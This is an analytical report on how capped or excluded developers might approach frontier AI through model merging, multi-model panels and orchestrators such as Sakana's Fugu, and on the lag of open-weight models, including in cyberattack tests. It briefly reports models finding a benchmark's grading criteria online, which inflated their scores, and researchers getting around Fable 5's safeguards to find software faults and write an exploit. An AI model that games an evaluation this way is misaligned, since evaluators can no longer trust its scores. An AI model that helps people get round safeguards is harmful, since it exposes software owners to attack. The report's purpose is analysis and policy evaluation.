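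TIES-Merging tries to reduce this kind of conflict. It first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, assuming they are noise. Then, for each parameter, it finds the sign of the remaining changes' sum and averages only the changes with that sign. If the task vectors are (4, 0) and (−1, 3), plain addition gives (3, 3), while TIES ignores the −1 and gives (4, 3). A related method, DARE, deletes a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which makes the vectors overlap less without changing their expected total.

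Model Stock decides how far to trust the average of the fine-tuned versions by looking at the angle θ between their task vectors. The merged model is t × average + (1 − t) × W₀, with

t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

for N versions. Two versions at an angle of 60 degrees give a t of two thirds. If the task vectors are at right angles, t is zero and the method returns the base model, which avoids damage only by discarding everything the versions learned.

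### Merging whatever is available

Most tests of merging use specialist models that the researchers trained for the purpose. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) instead used models that others had already published. The researchers took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two Llama and two Qwen3, and twelve fine-tuned versions of each, made for purposes such as finance and medicine. They merged random sets of these versions with six methods and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks.

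Three of the methods work on the main directions of change in each layer instead of on individual parameters. TSV-Merge separates the directions that belong to different models, Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones after another method has merged the models. The table shows the change in average score from the base model, in points, averaged over the four base models.

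| Method | 2 models merged | 6 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the base model. Every merge it produced from six or more models beat the base, but generally by less than one point. The fine-tuned versions scored 1.11 points below their bases on average, so including a good model by luck doesn't fully explain the gain.

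The gain is small partly because the task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another. The software that Hitit and colleagues used averages the vectors, and the average of twelve equally long vectors at right angles is only 29 percent as long as each one, so the merged model stays close to the base. When the researchers summed the vectors instead, accuracy fell quickly as they raised λ. Model Stock barely moved from the base, as expected from its formula for such vectors, while TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved much further and did worst.

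Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beats the best single fine-tuned version, except with Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison is hard to rely on because, for Qwen3-4B, they report that 75 percent of the individual versions beat the one they call the best.

Merging worked better when the parent models had clearly separate specialties. The researchers took three versions of Qwen3-8B made for medicine and three for mathematics. A merge of all six did almost as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three specialists. This is a more encouraging result for a developer who can choose which models to merge, although it concerns keeping skills rather than improving them.

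### Larger models, and more of them

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments with Google's PaLM-2 at four sizes, from 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a specialist model for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarising and sentiment analysis, and merged two to eight specialists at a time. They scored each merged model against the specialists, with 1 meaning it did as well on each task as the specialist for that task.

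Merging worked much better when the base model had already been trained to follow instructions. With 8-billion-parameter specialists made from the plain pre-trained model, the score fell from 0.66 for two specialists to 0.39 for eight. With specialists made from Google's instruction-trained version, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models nearly always merged better than smaller ones, and the 64-billion-parameter merges from the instruction-trained base performed nearly as well as their specialists. At that size, the four merging methods tested performed about equally well.

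Merging helped more on tasks that none of the specialists had been trained on. The merged models usually beat their base model on these tasks. Merges of more than six specialists also beat a single model fine-tuned on all eight kinds of task together, but only when the models were instruction-trained and had at least 24 billion parameters.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula behind such results. They made 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using specialists in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. On average it followed

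loss = L* + B/N^β + A/(N^γ × (k + b))

where N is the number of parameters, k is the number of specialists merged and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Only the last term depends on k. If b is zero, going from one specialist to two removes half of that term, while going from eight to nine removes one seventy-second. Six of the nine specialists were enough for about 90 percent of the improvement, and on ordinary benchmarks the gains flattened after about three. Some of the early improvement is also unsurprising, since a specialist in algebra does badly when tested on chemistry and programming too.

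The first two terms set a floor on the loss that merging more specialists cannot lower, but a larger base model does. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 at 32 billion. Better specialists could also lower the floor, but this would require training them.

None of these results favours the developer with the smaller model. The owner of a frontier model can merge its own fine-tuned versions, and if the trend with model size continues, merging will reduce their performance less. Yadav and colleagues report that the makers of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 already used merging to build those models.

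### Reasoning survives, tool use does not

The older benchmarks in these studies barely test long reasoning or tool use. Cai and colleagues tested both by training five specialists from each of three bases and merging each set of five. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-8B. DELLA is a variant of DARE that takes the size of each change into account when deciding what to delete. MOPD trains one model on its own answers instead of merging weights, with the specialist for each subject correcting it token by token.

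| Test | Specialist in the subject | Task arithmetic | DELLA | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 69.8 | 75.6 | 67.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 43.5 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 42.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.9 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 45.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.6 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 67.5 | 31.5 | 37.8 | 66.9 |

The programming result is some of the best evidence for merging because it shows that a merged model can do better than all of its parents on a task. Both merged models beat the programming specialist by at least seven points, apparently because the other parents had learned something useful for programming from their training in mathematics and science.

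Task arithmetic, however, lost almost everything that the tool specialist had learned about tool use. It scored 31.5 percent on the tool-use test, while the four specialists with no tool training scored between 28.4 and 29.8 percent. Cai and colleagues compared the size, direction and conflicts of the parameter changes but could not fully explain the loss. The loss matters to an excluded developer because a model that calls tools badly will probably gain little from a good harness. MOPD preserved tool use, but it took about 10 hours of training for the 4-billion-parameter model, not counting data preparation.

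The good results for reasoning also depended on the base model. With Llama-3.2-3B, all six merging methods tested scored below the specialist models on every benchmark. The best method averaged 57 percent of the specialists' scores, and only 11 percent on its worst benchmark.

### Evolutionary merging

Choosing how much of each parent model to use is largely guesswork, so Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) automated it in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. Their company, Sakana AI, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English. An evolutionary algorithm generated settings for merging them with a combination of DARE and TIES, scored each resulting model on 1,069 translated problems, and generated new settings closer to the best ones. After 1,000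 trials, the researchers tested the best model on 250 other problems.

They also evolved a different kind of merge, which leaves each model's layers intact, by searching for a good order in which to pass the text through them. In principle, the models don't need to share a base model for this. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved with its reasoning written in Japanese.

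| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| DARE and TIES with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge of parameters | 52.0% |
| Evolved order of layers | 36.4% |
| Both together | 55.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% |

No other merging experiment shows such a large gain from such weak parents. The parameter merge, a 7-billion-parameter model, also beat Llama 2 70B, which solved 18.0 percent of the problems. The same approach worked with two 13-billion-parameter parents. They solved 13.2 and 8.0 percent of the problems, and their merged model solved 34.0 percent.

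But these scores greatly understate the mathematics parents' mathematical ability. The one that solved 18.4 percent in Japanese solved 83.2 percent on the English test from which the problems came. In the 13-billion-parameter test, the mathematics parent failed some problems only because it answered in English, and others because it misunderstood the Japanese question or reasoned wrongly. The evolutionary merge combined one parent's mathematics with another's Japanese, but the resulting model was still worse at mathematics in Japanese than one of its parents was in English. Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that their merged models inherit the parents' limitations, including logically incoherent answers.

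Merging gains less when the parent models are already strong and similar. Kim and colleagues, at the South Korean firm VIDRAFT, merged the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B with a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning. They first measured which parts of each model responded most to reasoning problems, then used an evolutionary search to set how much the merge relied on those measurements. The merged model scored 86.9 percent on GPQA Diamond and ranked sixth among 1,252 models on a public leaderboard. Its parents scored 85.5 and 86.2 percent, and a simple average of their weights scored 86.1 percent.

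GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the lead over the stronger parent is between one and two questions. The researchers averaged 30 runs to reduce noise, but they picked their final model by its scores on reasoning benchmarks, which may have inflated the result. Evolutionary search without the measurements to guide it produced a model that scored 84.4 percent, worse than either parent.

### What merging offers an excluded developer

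The best argument for merging is that it takes little compute. The search for the 27-billion-parameter model took about five hours on one H100, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by MIRI's arithmetic, which is one fifty-thousandth of the MIRI cap. Several firms could also each fine-tune the same open model for a different subject, on their own chips and without sharing data, and then merge the results into one model that has most of the separate skills. None of them would need a large cluster, although a regulator might count the compute used to fine-tune the parent models towards a cap.

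The new skills come from that fine-tuning, which takes far more compute than the merge. Sakana's Japanese parent model had been trained on an additional 100 billion tokens, which Akiba and colleagues say took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. By the usual formula, that is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below a cap of 10²⁴. Training the base models takes much more compute. A model with 27 billion parameters reaches the MIRI cap after about 6 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for the smaller Qwen3 models, so training Qwen3.5-27B probably exceeded the cap. An excluded developer could download that base model but could not lawfully have trained it.

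Some of the parent models also learned from stronger models. Wang and colleagues trained their specialists on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the reasoning parent in the VIDRAFT merge learned from reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In such cases, merging helps spread abilities that came from models closer to the frontier.

Kim and colleagues state that merging cannot supply a skill that neither parent has. The other experiments are consistent with this. Merged models sometimes outperformed all their parents, as in programming and Japanese mathematics, but they did so by combining what different parents had already learned. Merging models that all lack some dangerous ability would probably not produce it, though it might if the ability consists of parts that separate models already have.

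The evidence comes mostly from small models. *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim* (2026) still tests its method on language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which it describes as harder to merge than image models because their abilities are more varied. The largest models in these experiments have 64 and 72 billion parameters, and both studies that tested models of this size found that larger models are easier to merge.

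## Reports from firms that combined existing models

Merging requires the models' weights, but panels and orchestrators need only their answers. They can combine closed and open models of any size or design, and a firm can rent all of them without training a large model itself. Several such firms reported in 2025 and 2026 that their systems matched or beat the best single model. The implications for an excluded developer depend on which models each firm had available.

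### Does a mixture beat its best member?

In a panel with a synthesising model, several models (the proposers) each answer the request. Another model (the aggregator or synthesiser) then reads all the answers and writes a new one. Unlike a majority vote, this works for essays and other answers that a program can't simply count, and the synthesiser can combine correct points from different answers.

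*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested a panel of six open-weight models, arranged in layers so that later models could improve on earlier answers. In the main test, AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's responses to everyday instructions with GPT-4's. The score is the share of comparisons the system wins, adjusted so that longer answers have no advantage. The panel scored 65.1 percent, while its strongest member, WizardLM 8x22B, scored 51.3 percent alone. The panel also beat GPT-4o, a leading closed model at the time. Having GPT-4o write the final answer raised the panel's score only to 65.7 percent.

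Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models caused the gain. A two-layer version with the same kind of panel scored 59.1 percent. When they replaced the answers from six different models with six answers from WizardLM alone and kept the same aggregator, the score rose to 65.7 percent. The other five models had scored between 25.4 and 43.9 percent on their own, so including them gave the aggregator worse answers to work with. In more than 200 further experiments, the researchers found that variety among the answers helps but quality matters more.

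Much of a panel's benefit may therefore come from repeated sampling, after which a model rewrites the samples instead of choosing among them. Anyone with a stronger model can use the same method and get better samples.

Li, Lin and colleagues tested whether mixing works better when the models have different specialties. They used three small open models, one general, one for mathematics and one for programming. On all three tests, combining six answers from the best specialist for the subject beat all 13 mixtures they tried. But a poor aggregator, the model that combines the answers, can lower the score. With the general model as aggregator, the system scored 68.4 percent on the MATH problems, less than the 69.6 percent that the mathematics model scored alone. With the mathematics model as its own aggregator, the score was 69.8 percent.

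Using the best specialist requires knowing which one it is. When the researchers combined the three subjects into a single test, two of the mixtures did beat resampling one model, by 0.17 and 0.35 percent.

These panels used only open-weight models, so they are direct evidence of what a developer could do with downloaded models alone. But AlpacaEval is a weak test of capability. By 2025, fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with only 9 billion parameters led its leaderboard, and one of them rose from 76.7 to 78.5 percent by combining four of its own answers. Models this small easily beat GPT-4o on the test, so it probably measures how well a response matches the judge's preferences more than how hard a problem the model can solve.

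### Training a model to delegate

A trained orchestrator chooses which models receive each request and which one writes the answer, whereas a fixed panel uses the same models in the same roles every time. Researchers at Sakana AI, the Japanese company that ran the evolutionary merging experiment, presented two orchestrators, TRINITY and the Conductor, at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains both.

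TRINITY selects one model at each turn and gives it one of several roles. The Conductor writes a plan in ordinary language. Each step contains a subtask, the number of the model that should do it, and an access list of the earlier answers the model may read. If the first three steps have empty access lists and the fourth can read all three answers, the plan is a panel with a synthesiser. If each step can read only the previous answer, the plan is a chain of revisions.

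The Conductor learns which plans work through reinforcement learning. A plan gets a reward of 0 if the software cannot read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if it leads to a right answer. The Conductor doesn't need to solve the problem itself, so it can be much smaller than the models it directs, but it still requires a training run.

One task from the technical report involved setting up a server for software packages:

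1. The orchestrator assigned the work to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which built the server and checked that it was reachable.
2. It then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for faults. Opus found several, and discovered that the successful check had actually reached a different server process that was still running.
3. GPT-5.5 received these findings and completed the server correctly.

In this case, a second model caught a mistake that the first had missed. The result also depended heavily on the worker models themselves, which were both among the strongest then on sale.

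### Poetiq's record with Gemini 3 Pro

Poetiq, a small American company, builds software that directs models trained by other developers. On ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of coloured-grid puzzles, its system has a model propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it. In December 2025 the system scored 54 percent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores about 31 percent on its own.

But Poetiq set its record with Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models in the world that month. Poetiq also ran its system with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and presented those results mainly as an example of low cost. Imbue's code-evolution system likewise did far better with a Gemini model than with an open-weight one.

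Poetiq's advantage over frontier models was also brief. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in the same month, scored almost 60 percent in the pivotools test without Python. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but Poetiq's software seems to have raised performance about as much as the next generation of models did.

### OpenRouter's cheap panel

OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through a single interface. Its Fusion service sends a request to several models at once, each of which can search the web and read pages. A judge model lists where their answers agree or conflict, what they leave out, and which useful points appear in only one answer. A final model then writes the answer from that analysis. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, by Brian Thomas, reports OpenRouter's tests of the service in June 2026.

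The company used DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 weighted criteria for accuracy, depth, presentation and citations, and a response loses points for errors such as dangerous medical advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every response three times.

Fusion's cheap panel consisted of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scored 64.7 percent at half the cost of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, which scored 65.3 percent. An earlier version of the post, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), gave OpenRouter's results from May. The table compares the percentage scores in the two versions.

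| System | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6 | 60.3 |
| Panel of those three | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus alone (4.7 in May, 4.8 in June) | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| Opus 4.8 paired with itself | – | 65.5 |
| Panel of Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | – | 65.3 |
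| Panel of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | – | 69.0 |

In June, Opus 4.8 wrote the cheap panel's final answer, so the result doesn't show what the three cheap models could do without help from a model close to the frontier. Opus scored 65.5 percent when it combined two of its own answers, 0.8 points higher than when it combined the answers of the three cheap models. The difference is small, but it agrees with the finding of Li, Lin and colleagues that resampling a good model can beat mixing in weaker ones.

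DeepSeek V4 Pro, a member of the cheap panel, scored 60.3 percent alone, higher than either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. The full panel and its synthesiser scored only 4.4 points higher than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own score is arguably the more important result for an excluded developer, since anyone can download the model.

The May figures, if correct, suggest instead that the cheap panel hardly needed Opus. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the panel's answer in that version, and the panel still scored 63.8 percent, almost 22 points more than its best member scored alone. But between May and June, DeepSeek's solo score rose by 20 points and Kimi's by 26, while the panel's rose by less than one.

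Thomas says in the June version that the models had been finding DRACO's grading criteria online, and that all the June results came after OpenRouter blocked those pages. The May version doesn't mention the problem. Blocking the pages should have lowered scores, if anything, so some other change to the test must explain why DeepSeek and Kimi improved so much. The June gain of 4.4 points is the safer figure because the panel and its members were tested with the same tools after the fix.

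Fable's score also covers only 93 of the 100 tasks, because its content filters blocked the other seven. If Fable had averaged about 57 percent on those seven, it would have tied with the cheap panel. The two are close on this benchmark, but it is uncertain which ranks higher.

In OpenRouter's figures, Fable alone led DeepSeek, the best of the cheap models, by 5.0 points, and the panel of Fable and GPT-5.5 led the cheap panel by 4.3 points. Fusion raised scores on both sides but barely changed the gap between them.

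The gap is probably wider on other work. Thomas says Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable, and that DRACO lacks the long tasks that Fable excels at. OpenRouter also limited how often each model could use its tools, which may have held back models such as Opus that benefit from more frequent use. Adding a weaker model to a panel doesn't always help. In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 lowered the score in six of DRACO's ten fields and left the average almost unchanged.

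The method is easy to copy. *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes how the makers of vLLM, open-source software for running models, built panels and judges into their routing system. An excluded developer could use this to run a panel on its own chips with only downloaded models. Neither version of OpenRouter's results includes such a panel.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Fusion and Sakana's Fugu attracted particular interest in June 2026 because, for nearly three weeks, nobody could buy access to Fable 5. Anthropic had released it on 9 June with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

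On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

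Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify faults in software. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a fault. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same faults, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

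Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

The order restricted who could use two finished models. It did not limit training, and foreign firms could still rent every other American model. A company affected by the order was in a much better position than a developer under a training cap whose only strong models are the ones it can download.

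### Fugu and the models behind it

Sakana AI launched Fugu that month in response to the restrictions. In *Sakana Fugu*, the company promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and said that the system could match Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Customers send requests to Fugu as if it were a single model, and an orchestrator, which Sakana AI describes as a small language model, calls other models. The strongest of these were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

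There are two versions. The faster one, plain Fugu, builds on TRINITY and selects a single worker for each step, without assigning roles. To train it, Sakana first ran every worker several times on questions with known answers. It then taught the orchestrator to prefer the workers that had done best. For each question, the target share for a worker is proportional to

exp(average score / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the training favours the best worker. Suppose three workers average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on a question. With τ at 0.2, their target shares are 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. Fugu therefore learns that the second worker is a reasonable alternative, which it would not learn from a label that named only the winner.

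Some models answer questions well but use tools badly, so Sakana added a second stage with complete programming tasks. In this stage, it tuned the orchestrator with an evolutionary algorithm, as in its merging experiment, and scored each version by how often it completed the tasks.

The stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, builds on the Conductor and writes plans of up to five steps. Within a plan, each worker sees another's work only if the access list allows it. Without this rule, later workers tended to follow what the first had started, and the benefit of using different models disappeared.

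The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* compares both versions with the three closed models. The table gives percentage scores, with the best of the three in the second column.

| Test | Best single model | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 69.2 (Opus) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 78.2 (GPT) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.5 (Gemini) | 92.9 | 93.2 |
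| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 88.4 (GPT) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 (Opus) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 84.2 (Opus) | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3 (Gemini) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode | 58.9 (Gemini) | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 74.3 (GPT) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
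| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 94.8 (GPT) | 86.6 | 93.6 |

By Sakana's figures, Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4 percent over the eleven tests, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5, the best single model on average. A user who picked the best of the three models for each test would average 72.8. So choosing the right model for the type of task could account for more than half of Fugu-Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5. The remaining lead, about 1.5 points, would come from combining models or choosing between them more finely. That benefit is mostly in programming. On the two long-text tests and SciCode, Fugu-Ultra scored below the best model in its pool.

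Plain Fugu did much worse on software repairs. It scored ten points below Opus even though it could have sent every step to Opus, so learning which model to use is evidently still an unsolved problem.

These comparisons aren't fully controlled. Most of the single-model scores came from the models' developers, while Sakana ran Fugu in simple harnesses. Since the developers had an incentive to use good harnesses, the comparison may understate Fugu's advantage on the programming tests.

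Sakana also ran a few experiments with the same setup for every system. In one, which Sakana repeated three times, each system had 123 attempts to improve the training of a small language model. The score was the prediction error, so lower is better. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model averaged 0.9781. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between Fugu-Ultra's repeats, 0.0019, so the two were effectively equal.

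Fugu-Ultra beat the best single model at writing a program that recovers the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered over the page. It scored 0.776 against the single model's 0.642, where 1 is perfect. But the test had only 25 pages, and plain Fugu scored 0.473.

The promise about export controls is harder to defend than the benchmark scores. All three closed models Sakana named come from American companies, and another order like the one of 12 June could cut off any of them. Sakana says Fugu can replace a model that becomes unavailable. That would help if one provider withdrew, but The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* points out that Fugu has fewer options if several top providers restrict access at once.

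The next version's performance also depended on the models in its pool. In *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, Sakana AI credits gains of up to 7.9 points to the newest frontier models in the pool. It also reports that the upgraded system beats Fable 5 on complex programming and reasoning without using that model. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* says that Sakana needs about two weeks to add a new top model, and that critics of the first version had complained about slow speed, heavy token use and poor results.

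A firm like Sakana can therefore stay very near the frontier, and sometimes ahead of any single model, as long as frontier developers keep selling it access. Under a training cap with one licensed project, that project would decide whether to offer access. It could also build its own orchestrator, with its unreleased models as workers.

Sakana has been moving towards open models, which no provider can switch off. *Fugu blends models task by task* reports that the June pool already included some open models, which the company did not name. In August, Sakana announced plans to add Nvidia's open Nemotron models. In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) presented Fugu Max as a low-cost system with the company's largest pool yet of open and specialised models. Sakana markets the other new version, Fugu Ultra v2, as its most capable, and says that this system no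 longer needs frontier models. Testing Fugu Ultra v2 without any closed models would provide far better evidence of a capped developer's prospects than the June results do.

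## What released models show about compute and the gap to the frontier

A developer that cannot rent closed models has to use open-weight ones. Several groups have measured how far these trail the closed frontier, usually in months. They take the best open model, find when a closed model first scored as well, and count the time since then. This gap measures how old the open model's abilities are, but estimating how long open developers will need to reach today's frontier requires a forecast.

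### How far open models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post, explains that the index gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The standard formula for such a scale is

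expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50 percent and one with an ability of 158 scores 69 percent. The closed models led by an average of eight ability points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch calculated the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the closed record-holder was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older record-holder in at least 5 percent of these samples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch instead required the open model's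 estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Other estimates use different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cyberattacks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The table also includes an earlier Epoch AI estimate and a count over 17 benchmarks that separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

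| Date | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
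| December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days |

The December figure is for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka finds no steady trend in earlier releases. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

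The measured gap to the frontier depends heavily on the index. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index when the company announced it in July 2026. On the Progress Index it was 95 days behind, counting from the later release of its weights. On the ECI, scaling01's preliminary estimate of the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was strong at programming. In advanced mathematics it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

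In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the gap to the frontier would reach zero on 3 December 2026. However, the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The gap did nearly close on the Intelligence Index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra, which then shared first place on Epoch's index. On 3 December, the open model was still three months behind on the Progress Index.

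The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably the most important one in the table. Both figures come from setting thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measuring the time between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

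Developers of open models may tune them to public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch gives such tuning as one reason its own figure may be too low. But testers also tend to run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from the developers, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores.

### Cybersecurity

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps across a corporate network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and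 then stalled.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in its tests has narrowed. AISI also repeated the comparison with a larger set of short tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, up from at most 12.5 million. Each open model still matched the same closed models, so allowing both sides more inference compute did not bring the open models any closer.

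Epoch's October figure comes from GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

A model can be only months behind the frontier and still perform much worse. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, that included writing working exploits for known vulnerabilities. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but that it was significantly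 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Open models have matched closed ones on at least one security benchmark. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an attack and writes a rule to detect it. The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages and scores unfinished tasks as zero. With a limit of 300 messages, the open GLM-5.3-flash averaged 0.74 out of 1 and cost $2, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.69 and cost $50.

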